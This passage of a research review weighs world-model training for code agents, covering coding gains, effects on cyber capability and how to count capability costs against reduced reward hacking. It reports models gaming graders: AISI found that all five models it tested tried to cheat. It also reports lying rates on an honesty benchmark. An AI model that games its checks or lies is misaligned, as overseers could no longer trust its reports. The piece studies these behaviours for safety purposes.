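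The outcome also depends on the training data. Two earlier methods, SemCoder and CODEI/O, fine-tune the same base model on explanations of how programs turn inputs into outputs. In Tang and colleagues' tests, SemCoder raised the model's prediction score from 60.8% to 63.2% and its code-writing score from 51.0% to 52.1%, while CODEI/O lowered these scores to 60.1% and 49.0%. Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference, since the base model could already solve about 70% of a sample of SemCoder's problems, while a much stronger model failed on about half of CODEI/O's. Tang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results show that training on execution can leave a model no better at either task.

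Meta also tested whether its Code World Model could tell if a program would ever stop running. Half the programs in the test stop and half don't, so a model that always answered "stops" would score 50%. Without reasoning first, the Code World Model scored 37%, while Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, scored 49%. When they reasoned first, both scored about 94%. *CWM* points out that a finite trace can't show that a program runs forever, which may explain why training on millions of traces gave the model no visible advantage.

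### Tool use and other agent tasks

Prediction has a more direct use in agent tasks. Guo and colleagues trained a small Cohere model to predict the benchmark checker's verdict on a tool call. They applied this method, called DyMo, during fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both.

| State prediction in | Average over task categories | Average over all test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 80.3% | 80.2% |
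| Fine-tuning only | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| Both stages | 83.6% | 86.7% |

All four models had both stages of training, so state prediction added 3.3 or 6.5 points, depending on how the categories are weighted. Most of the gain came from requests that require a correctly structured call, where the success rate rose from 76.1% to 85.6%. State prediction improved performance on the actual task more than execution prediction improved code writing.

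The test conditions favoured the method. The model learned the checker's verdicts from logs of earlier runs on the same benchmark, and reinforcement learning used four-fifths of the benchmark's requests. Each task also involved only one turn, so the results are weak evidence about long sequences of actions. The one sign of harm was that, after fine-tuning, the model with state prediction scored lower at calling a tool when one fitted the request, falling from 70.7% to 63.4%, although it was better at refusing when none did. The model may have become too cautious, but this category is so small that the fall could be chance.

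Longer tasks also show gains. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to predict observations before it imitated successful agents and went through reinforcement learning. It had higher final success on household and science tasks than a model that skipped the prediction stage, with a reported gain of 15% on the science tasks. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* also reports gains when prediction came before training on task reward.

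These results agree with those from the agent recordings in Meta's experiment and the terminal agents of Shrivastava and colleagues. Training on state prediction seems to help agents more than training on execution traces, perhaps because the data comes from the kind of environment the agent later acts in. But the comparison agents in Li and colleagues' study had less training, and none of these studies included training on false observations. Che and colleagues found that such training kept most of the gain in household tasks, so better prediction may not be why these agents did better.

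### Where the predictions fail

A model can't use its predictions reliably if they become inaccurate on realistic programs. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where Meta's model goes wrong when it writes out execution traces. The model predicted 85.0% of outputs correctly on CRUXEval and 91.4% on a version of HumanEval that tests output prediction instead of program writing.

Some traces grew too long because the model writes down the variables after every step. On a long loop, it can reach its limit of 8,000 tokens before it gets to the answer. This happened in 0.8% of CRUXEval cases and 4.1% of HumanEval cases, even though both consist mostly of short functions. Large programs would presumably exceed the limit far more often.

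Text values (strings) caused most of the other errors. On CRUXEval, strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani tested this by nesting simple functions, so that each result became the next function's input. With numbers, lists and other non-string types, the model was right every time at five levels of nesting, though he tried only ten examples of each type. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% at two levels to 25% at five.

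The model handled individual string functions correctly 95.3% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would still be right about 79% of the time after five steps, so something makes the errors compound. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The string `-.` is a single token on its own, but in `a-.-.b` the same characters belong to different tokens, so a model asked to split the text at `-.` may fail to find it.

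This weakness could matter for agents, because file names, commands and error messages are all strings. But Rahmani tested only Python functions, and a model trained on terminal output might handle these strings better.

A third test required the model to track variables as a program repeatedly rearranged their values. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because the model miscopied the next command and then correctly worked out the wrong command's result. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, the model tracked the values correctly 90% of the time after 128 steps. An agent that receives a real reply after each command is closer to this second setup, so copying errors are a greater risk for an agent that plans many steps ahead from its own predictions.

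For the execution traces that Rahmani's paper studies, Meta's own comparison doesn't support the claim in his introduction that code world models bring substantial gains on software engineering benchmarks.

### The gains side by side

Gains in the table below are in percentage points unless otherwise noted. The prediction tests differ too much to rank the methods by them.

| Study | What the model learns to predict | Baseline for the task gain | Gain on prediction | Gain on code writing or agent tasks |
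|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CWM*, traces | Variables and lines as a program runs | Same 8B model with pull requests | 29.3 on outputs, 5.7 on inputs | −0.2 on software repair |
| *CWM*, agent recordings | Commands and the replies to them | Same model with pull requests and traces | 0.6 on outputs, 3.3 on inputs | 3.7 on software repair |
| Tang and colleagues | Outputs, inputs and intermediate steps | Unit-test training alone | 20.0 over the base model | 3.2 on code writing |
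| Wang and colleagues | Values at print statements, and the answer | Untuned base model | 16.4 on final answers | 1.4 on code writing |
| Guo and colleagues | The checker's verdict on a tool call | Same two stages without prediction | 93.6% correct, against about 71% for always guessing the commoner verdict | 3.3 or 6.5 on tool use, depending on weighting |
| Li and colleagues | The next observation | Same agent training without the prediction stage | 98.6% exact matches on science tasks, against 73.1% for the best prompted model | A reported 15% on science tasks |
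| *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* | The next observation | Task reward alone | 56 and 48 in predictions that human annotators accepted | 6.9 on household tasks, 5.7 on customer service |

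## Does world-model training raise cyber capability?

The coding gains were modest, but prediction might matter more in computer security than in ordinary programming. If it does, a method that adds three points on a coding benchmark could add considerably more on a security one.

### How prediction helps defenders and attackers

Security flaws often arise when a program receives an input its author never considered and does something the author never intended. For example, `double_until(0, 10)` loops forever because doubling zero gives zero, so `n` never reaches 10. A website that ran this function on numbers submitted by the public could hang.

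A model that tracks `n` through the loop can find this flaw by reading the code. A defender could then add a check that rejects values below 1 and predict the results of a few more calls to confirm that normal inputs still work. An attacker could use the same prediction to choose a harmful input. Unless it reasoned first, however, Meta's Code World Model did badly at predicting whether programs would stop.

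State prediction applies to whole systems. An administrator about to change a network's settings wants to know which weaknesses the change will close and which services it will break, while an intruder wants to know whether an action will work and whether anyone will notice. Prediction should be more useful in security than in coding, mainly because intruders can't rely on trial and error as safely as coding agents do. A failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owners.

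Current tests may not show that advantage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a clumsy attempt had few consequences for the agent. Leading models also learn a lot by experimenting. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that two OpenAI models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned across systems.

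Better prediction may not help attackers and defenders equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the welfare effects of releasing a model's weights, distinguishes having a capability from having protection in place. A defender who finds a flaw is safer only once the repair reaches the systems in use, and the paper lists the time this takes among six quantities that nobody has measured. Defenders can still benefit, though. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used leading models to search a staging version of their own research platform for faulty settings, and fixed several real problems.

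### Meta's security tests

The most detailed security results for a model with world-model training come from *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing the Code World Model, Meta compared it with three open-weight models to look for signs of two abilities that Meta's safety framework treats as potentially catastrophic: breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them.

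The cyber evaluations used multiple-choice questions about security and three sets of practical tasks. Most of the practical tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find and exploit a flaw in a system built for the purpose. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
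|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of intermediate steps on those machines | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Meta's private exploitation challenges solved, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The models did not compromise any Hack The Box machine, even though the researchers told them which kinds of flaws were present and gave them the correct result whenever they failed a step.

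The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concludes that the model is comparable to or weaker than the other three. That is fair overall, although the model solved three more Cybench challenges than Llama 4 Maverick. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to reliably distinguish the four models.

Meta's 32-billion-parameter model tied with Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for each token. The two models also differ in their data and later training, so the tie doesn't show how much the world-model data added. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical model trained without that data, and the report doesn't include one.

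The tests also leave out much of what real attackers do. The agents had only a command line and Python, and no test involved a full corporate network with people defending it. Song and colleagues chose the 15-minute limit because successful attempts normally finished well before it. The limit was probably reasonable for these models but wouldn't be for newer ones. AISI found that since November 2025, leading models have been able to use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before effectively.

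### Why Meta released the weights

Meta argued that the model could be released because it added no serious risk to what people could already download. This argument only requires the tests to rank the models correctly, so a time limit that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't weaken it. Song and colleagues also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a challenge without trying to solve it. If this lowered its score, the existing baseline was higher than the tests showed, which strengthens Meta's case.

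The weak point is that Song and colleagues did not study malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a released model to remove its refusals or make it better at cyberattacks. They assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, though they said they intended to study the issue later. Critics objected that this assumption doesn't hold, because anyone with the skills can retrain an open-weight model and publish the result for everyone else.

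The critics are right about the assumption, but anyone who could retrain the Code World Model could also retrain the three comparison models. Leaving out retraining undermines Meta's ranking only if the Code World Model would gain more from it than the other models would. It might, if world-model data gives later training a better starting point, as Meta expects. Tests of the model as released would not detect this advantage.

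The baseline also rises as open models improve. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A rule that permits any release no more dangerous than existing open models will therefore permit more dangerous models over time.

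Even if Meta was right to release this model, its argument has little bearing on whether to recommend the training method. Another developer could apply the method to a far more capable model, for which these four scores would be irrelevant.

### What Meta measured about the model's conduct

The report publishes results for one propensity test, the MASK honesty benchmark, which has 1,000 scenarios that put pressure on a model to contradict what it knows. In cases where the researchers could establish what the model knew, the Code World Model avoided lying 44.8% of the time when they judged only its final answer, and 55.5% when they also counted its written reasoning. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.4%, Llama 4 Maverick 49.8% and gpt-oss-120b 87.3%. Meta also ran tests of power-seeking and resistance to correction but withheld the results as too preliminary to interpret.

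None of the published results measures whether the model exploits a grader. Capture-the-flag challenges could measure this, since an agent can sometimes get the flag by a route the rules forbid. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI looked for this in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all five tried to get around the rules. Such shortcuts can also inflate security scores.

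### Traces and the detection of flaws

An older study comes much closer to isolating the effect of execution prediction. In *TRACED*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) took UnixCoder, a small model that had learned to fill in missing code, and trained it further on 121,319 execution traces of C programs. The model had to predict which lines would run and roughly what value each variable would have, using categories such as "zero" and "large negative". It also continued to train on filling in missing code.

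They then fine-tuned the model to label functions as vulnerable or safe, and compared it with UnixCoder on three datasets:

| Dataset | Functions in the test | UnixCoder | With trace training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal (F1 score) | 4,535 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| D2A (accuracy) | 619 | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| CodeXGLUE-Devign (accuracy) | 2,732 | 65.3% | 65.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. It suits ReVeal because only about one in eleven of its functions is vulnerable. The other two datasets are balanced, so guessing would get about half right.

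All three differences favour trace training, but they are small. The gain is about six functions on D2A and about sixteen on CodeXGLUE-Devign, and either could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also trained with two learning rates and reported whichever model did better, which slightly favours their method.

Some of the gain may come from training on more C code. To test this, the researchers trained a text-only version on the same programs, without the execution targets. On predicting the full path through a program, UnixCoder scored 63.7%, the text-only version 65.6%, and the trace-trained model 71.6%, so extra code accounted for about a quarter of the improvement. On predicting all the variable values in a run, it accounted for more than a third. The paper doesn't report how well the text-only version finds vulnerabilities, so extra code's share of that gain can't be calculated.

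Predicting a program's variables can expose a flaw. In one example, a program loops `n` times without ever setting `n`, so the variable holds whatever was left in memory. UnixCoder predicted that `n` would be zero, while the trace-trained model correctly predicted a large negative number, a sign that something was wrong. But the model was trained only on traces of programs running without errors on valid inputs. Many security flaws appear only when a program receives an input it can't handle, so different traces might have helped more.

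### Practice in a simulated terminal

World models could also help security agents by giving them somewhere to practise. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes a simulator generated automatically from recordings of an emulated computer network. Training agents in the simulator took a fraction of the time it would have taken in the emulated network, and the agents could then act in that network using the same actions.

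Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, did something similar with language models. They collected 6,188 published accounts of how people solved capture-the-flag challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 then played the contestant, and another played the terminal, inventing a plausible reply to each command instead of running it on a real system. The copy playing the terminal had access to the human solution and could give short hints when the contestant got stuck.

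The researchers kept attempts that reached the correct flag and passed further checks, which left 9,464 recordings short enough to train on. They fine-tuned eight models on these and tested them on 323 challenges from three benchmarks, with one attempt at each:

| Starting model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% |
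| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Every model improved, so a language model that imitates a terminal can generate useful security training. But the study doesn't test whether learning to predict a terminal makes an agent better at security. The training included worked solutions, so some of the gain must come from the human expertise behind them. DeepSeek-V3 imitated the terminal by following instructions, without special training as a simulator. More accurate state prediction might produce more realistic practice and larger gains, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't compare simulators of different quality.

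The results do show why malicious fine-tuning matters. Training on fewer than ten thousand simulated recordings raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on Cybench from 5.0% to 17.5%. The Code World Model is the same size, and someone could presumably give it the same training.

### Does coding ability carry over to security?

Much of the concern about cyber capability assumes that anything that improves a model's coding also improves its hacking. Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how strongly coding and hacking scores correlate across models, or of how much of that correlation remains after controlling for model size and release date.

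The two SWE-agent-LM models in the table are evidence that skill at repairing software doesn't automatically transfer to security. Their developers trained them specifically for software repair, yet they did worse on security tasks than general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills needed for debugging and code completion don't transfer to security tasks.

That conclusion goes too far. The 7B model scored zero because it couldn't follow the instructions, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to severe overfitting, so its score is weak evidence of what it knows about security. The scores after fine-tuning are more informative. The two 7B models scored 16.7% and 16.8%, and the 32B models 26.3% and 27.9%. Training in software repair doesn't seem to have done lasting harm, but it gave no advantage either. The comparison is inexact because the SWE-agent-LM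 models were built on Qwen2.5-Coder, not on the general models they are compared with.

Meta's results support the same conclusion. *CWM* reports that the model competes with larger ones on software repair, but the model showed no corresponding advantage in security.

Among the most advanced models, coding and security skills have improved together. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need to do the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

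These are general-purpose models, so whatever improves them overall seems to improve their hacking too. But newer models also tend to be trained with more computation, more data and longer reinforcement learning, which would raise coding and security scores together even if neither skill contributed to the other. The trend therefore can't show what would happen if a developer added execution traces and changed nothing else.

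### Cyber ability in late 2026

The leading models are now far more capable than any in Meta's comparison. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

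This resembles the first of the two outcomes in Meta's framework, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

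OpenAI also judges the ability to be serious. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for them. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same Critical level.

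### How much of the cyber cost is measured

The measured gain in cyber capability is small. World-model training made one small model from 2023 better at spotting vulnerable functions, by 0.6 to 3 points. No study measures how much execution or state prediction adds to a modern agent's ability to attack or defend a system.

The rest is inference: world-model training improves coding, and better coding improves hacking. The first step has some support, though the coding gains were only a few points and their cause is uncertain. The second has no support from controlled studies, and the results from software-repair models are somewhat against it. The inference could also underestimate the effect, because prediction may help intruders in ways that coding tests don't measure. It is reasonable to expect some increase in cyber capability, but nobody can yet quantify it.

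Meta could get a first estimate by running security tests on the 8-billion-parameter models it has already trained with and without traces and agent recordings. Existing benchmarks would detect only a large effect. Distinguishing a 25% success rate from 30% takes about 1,250 challenges per model, by the same calculation as for hack rates, and Cybench has 40. The 323 challenges that Zhuo and colleagues used are roughly enough to detect a rise from 25% to 35%. Comparing the models challenge by challenge would help, but a gain as small as those on coding benchmarks could still go undetected.

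## How should a safety researcher count the capability cost?

Suppose a matched comparison showed that world-model training lowers an agent's reward-hacking rate by five percentage points but also makes it better at programming and perhaps at breaking into computer systems. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the added ability does and whether the agent would have gained it anyway.

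### The balance between safety and capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the idea of a capability externality with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A and tries to improve its score on some measure of safety. Model B scores better on safety and has the same general ability, so it is clearly safer. Model C also scores better on safety but has more general ability, and this extra ability is the externality. Whether model C is safer is harder to judge, because intelligence helps a model avoid mistakes but also makes it more dangerous if it behaves badly or someone misuses it.

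Hendrycks and Mazeika use world models as an example, writing that a better one makes an agent more capable in general but can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. This puts world-model training in the same group as model C, although they cite no experiment showing the safety benefit.

They ask safety researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and advise the more cautious to avoid general capability gains altogether. Their main reason is that some kinds of safety improve by default as models get better, so safety research should add something beyond that. They also point out that many other people already work on capabilities, so a safety researcher can wait for their results and use them.

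A literal ratio would be a poor guide. Suppose one method cuts the hack rate by 1 point and adds 0.1 points of capability, while another cuts it by 20 points and adds 4. The first has a ratio of 10 and the second a ratio of 5, but the second removes twenty times as much hacking. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "ratio" loosely and advise measuring both effects. In their example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, so a new detection method counts as progress only if it does better than the classifier's accuracy would predict.

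### Six questions about world-model objectives

Their paper includes a questionnaire for researchers, with six questions about this balance. World-model objectives do badly on most of them:

- How does the work improve safety more than capability? Nobody can answer this yet, because no published study compares hack rates with and without a world-model objective.
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring dangers closer? A prediction loss lets an agent learn from tasks on which all its attempts fail, so developers could train on harder tasks. It might also teach the agent how its grader works.
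- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? Yes. Software repair, programming problems and tool use are standard targets of that research.
- Does it serve general goals? The questionnaire lists about twenty, including prediction, state estimation, planning and sequential decision-making. World-model training aims directly at the first two.
- Does general cognitive ability or education predict the same skill in people? Probably, since tracing a program by hand resembles an abstract puzzle, but this is a guess.
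- Does the safety benefit come with, or result from, added capability? Yes, if agents cheat less because they can solve more tasks. The argument that prediction targets are hard to game is a partial exception, because it concerns what the training avoids teaching.

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. The questions also show the kind of capability gain but not its size. The answers would be nearly the same for Meta's execution traces, which did not measurably improve software repair, as for a method that doubled an agent's success rate.

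Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) candidly discussed the capability cost of their work in an appendix to *The Expertise Problem*, a study of how a learning algorithm should choose among human teachers with different expertise. They conceded that better learning from human feedback could hasten general capabilities and allow more people to train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. They weren't certain, but they expected the work to reduce risk overall. They argued that human feedback helps models with tasks where success is hard to specify, such as alignment research, which might otherwise fall behind tasks that are easy to score.

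That defence doesn't apply to world-model objectives. An interpreter can score execution prediction exactly, and the coding tasks that this training is supposed to help with usually have tests already.

### Measuring how much of safety is capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely common safety benchmarks track general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

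1. They score many models on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models vary most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores and $w$ holds the weights, the models' capability scores are $Bw$.
3. They rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, then compute the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the two rankings agree.

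Across 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation. In the selected results below, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to be safer on that benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
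| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity section | Less knowledge that could help a cyberattack | −86.0% |

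For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could have improved those scores just by training a larger model.

Ren and colleagues didn't test for reward hacking. The closest behavior they tested is perhaps sycophancy, since a model can also earn approval by telling users what they want to hear instead of doing the job properly. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, which weakly suggests that reward hacking might too. They tested chat models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 70B, and later training methods may have changed the pattern.

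The choice of measure can also change the result. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

A hack rate can likewise mix how often an agent stalls with how often it cheats when it does. Suppose an agent stalls on 40% of its tasks and exploits the grader on half of those, for a hack rate of 20%. After training, it stalls on only 30% but still exploits the grader on half of those, so the rate falls to 15%. Users would see fewer exploits, but the agent is just as likely to cheat when it stalls. To detect this, researchers should also report the share of stalled attempts that end in an exploit. Comparing that share before and after training is still imperfect, because the tasks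 that stall the agent after training are probably harder.

### Calculating the differential effect

A correlation shows whether hacking tends to rise or fall with capability, but counting the cost requires knowing by how much. Let $\beta$ be the usual change in hack rate, in percentage points, for each extra point of capability. If a method adds $\Delta c$ points of capability and changes the hack rate by $\Delta h$, its differential effect is

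$$D = \beta\,\Delta c - \Delta h.$$

Suppose hack rates fall by 0.5 points for each point of capability, and a method adds 6 points of capability while lowering the hack rate by 5 points. The added capability alone would have lowered the rate by 3 points, so the differential effect is the remaining 2 points.

The next table compares that method with two others that also add 6 points of capability. All the numbers are invented.

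| Change in hack rate | $D$ if hacking falls with capability ($\beta = -0.5$) | $D$ if hacking rises with capability ($\beta = +0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 | 8 |
| −2 | −1 | 5 |
| +1 | −4 | 2 |

The sign of $\beta$ determines how the second method compares with ordinary progress. The method does worse if hacking normally falls with capability, and substantially better if hacking normally rises. The third method has a positive differential effect in the last column even though its agent hacks more than before, because ordinary progress would have increased hacking even more. Researchers should therefore report the actual change in hack rate alongside the differential effect.

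Current data don't establish whether hack rates rise or fall as models solve more tasks. In a straight-line fit to the 13 models in Thaman's benchmark, the hack rate rises by about 0.3 points for each extra point of tasks solved, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +1.1. Each of the invented slopes is roughly compatible with that interval.

The result also depends on how researchers measure capability. StepCodeReasoner gained 16.4 points on predicting outputs but only 1.4 on writing code. With a $\beta$ of −0.5, capability alone should reduce hacking by 8.2 points based on the first figure, but by only 0.7 based on the second. A capability score that relied heavily on execution prediction could therefore make a real safety gain look like an effect of added capability. The score should come from tasks that the method doesn't train directly.

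The comparison with an equally capable model, described earlier, avoids the need to estimate $\beta$.

### The precedent of learning from human feedback

Safety researchers have already argued at length about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made models both better behaved and more useful. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that people prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about everyday tasks makes models more capable in general. The 78.7% correlation for MT-Bench is consistent with that.

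Paul Christiano, first author of a 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF, defended the method. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* recounts that in 2023 he called it a "basic solution" that would help researchers move on to harder problems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he also argued that safety researchers contribute little to total progress in capabilities, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed up AI. He thought it increasingly likely that others would have developed RLHF anyway.

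One critic replied that human feedback was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Another commenter gave more credit to its free and convenient chat interface. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. A defender of the work estimated that this increase might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought the money would have several times the effect of ordinary AI spending. These were all guesses, but they show that people can roughly agree on the amount of money and still disagree about the harm.

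Another objection was that the safety researchers' work either made no difference, because others would have developed the method anyway, or was harmful, because it added capability. Christiano rejected both conclusions. He argued that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it is inevitable, and that a harm has to be compared with the benefits. His reply is sound, but timing matters for costs too, so researchers who take credit for an early safety improvement must also accept responsibility for the capability that arrived early with it.

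This point can be added to the earlier example, where the method lowers the hack rate by 5 points when $\beta$ is −0.5. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent would have gained the same 6 points of capability at about the same time anyway. Let $K$ be the harm those 6 points do apart from their effect on hacking, measured by how many extra points of hack rate a researcher would accept to avoid it.

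If the capability was coming anyway, the method's benefit is only the differential effect of 2, and it adds no harm. Otherwise, the benefit is the full 5 points minus $K$. The expected value is therefore

$$V = 2q + (1-q)(5-K).$$

This is positive as long as $K$ is less than $5 + 2q/(1-q)$. The limit is 5 if $q$ is zero, 7 if $q$ is one half, and 23 if $q$ is 0.9. A researcher can accept more potential harm when others would probably have added the capability anyway. For world-model training, how likely that is depends on what laboratories would do without encouragement.

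The formula also avoids double counting. Subtracting all of $K$ from the differential effect of 2 would mean assuming that the capability was coming anyway when counting the benefit, but not when counting the cost.

The precedent of human feedback gives world-model training only limited support. Human feedback changes which behaviour earns reward, while a prediction loss does not change the task reward. Human feedback was also meant to be a step towards other safety methods, such as debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge. World-model training might also lead to another safety method if a monitor could compare an agent's predictions with its actions, but this is still speculative.

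### The order in which technologies arrive

Some researchers focus on which technologies arrive first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) start with the example of low-emission technologies, which reduce the harm from climate change if they arrive early enough. They credit the general idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink and colleagues suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and favouring those that defend against it, improve safety or replace something more dangerous. This requires foreseeing a technology's effects and influencing its timing, which they conclude is sometimes possible.

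No one can yet foresee whether world-model training would reduce or increase risk, so this approach doesn't justify promoting or delaying it. It does suggest closing known loopholes before this training begins. In the earlier toy model, better prediction increased cheating when it made exploits succeed more often. With fewer exploits available, more of the benefit of better prediction would go to honest work.

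Another view is that useful safety work often can't be separated from capability. Ren and colleagues accept that safety and capability are intertwined, since more capable systems cause fewer accidents but can do more harm in the wrong hands. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to the argument that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems by saying that many important problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can use the capable models that others build.

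The inseparability argument is partly right about world-model training, because agents can't solve more tasks honestly without becoming more capable. But the amount of added capability varies between methods. In Meta's experiment, training on agent recordings came with a gain in software repair, while training on execution traces didn't. To limit added capability, a researcher could start with traces, though this would give up most of the benefit expected from greater competence. If traces still reduced hacking, the result would be especially valuable, because added capability couldn't easily explain it.

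### Why cyber gains may count for more

A point of cyber capability may deserve a heavier weight in $K$ than a point of general coding ability. Better coding mostly benefits the model's users, while a cyberattack harms people who never chose to use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also worry that hackers could steal dangerous AI systems and spread them, take control of otherwise safe systems, or attack power grids and worsen conflicts between major powers. Stealing or taking control of AI systems would undermine other safety work, since a thief with a model's weights can ignore the developer's safeguards.

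The −86.0% correlation in Ren and colleagues' results supports some concern that general capability brings knowledge useful for attacks. However, the benchmark tests knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The correlation also has the same weakness as AISI's trend, because the models differ in much more than coding ability.

Defensive use offsets some of the capability cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage research on AI for cyberdefence, but only on tools that are clearly defensive and hard to repurpose, such as threat detectors. They exclude automated penetration testers, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. By that standard, an agent that predicts how a computer will respond to commands is a doubtful case, because an intruder could use it as easily as an administrator. A model that labels vulnerable functions is closer to a detector, but it would also help an attacker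 who had the same code.

That standard is useful for choosing research projects, but it is too strict for estimating a method's total effect because defenders also benefit from tools that attackers can use. AISI's staff did so in their trial. A researcher should count such benefits only to the extent that defenders have access to the model and fix the problems it finds.

Suppose $q$ is one half, so the most harm a researcher can accept is 7. The researcher assigns a harm of 0.2 to each of the 6 points of coding ability, for a total of 1.2. The training also raises the success rate of cyberattacks by 2 points, and the researcher assigns a harm of 3 to each, which brings the total to 7.2, slightly above the limit. If defensive use offsets a third of the cyber harm, the total falls to 5.2 and the method becomes worthwhile.

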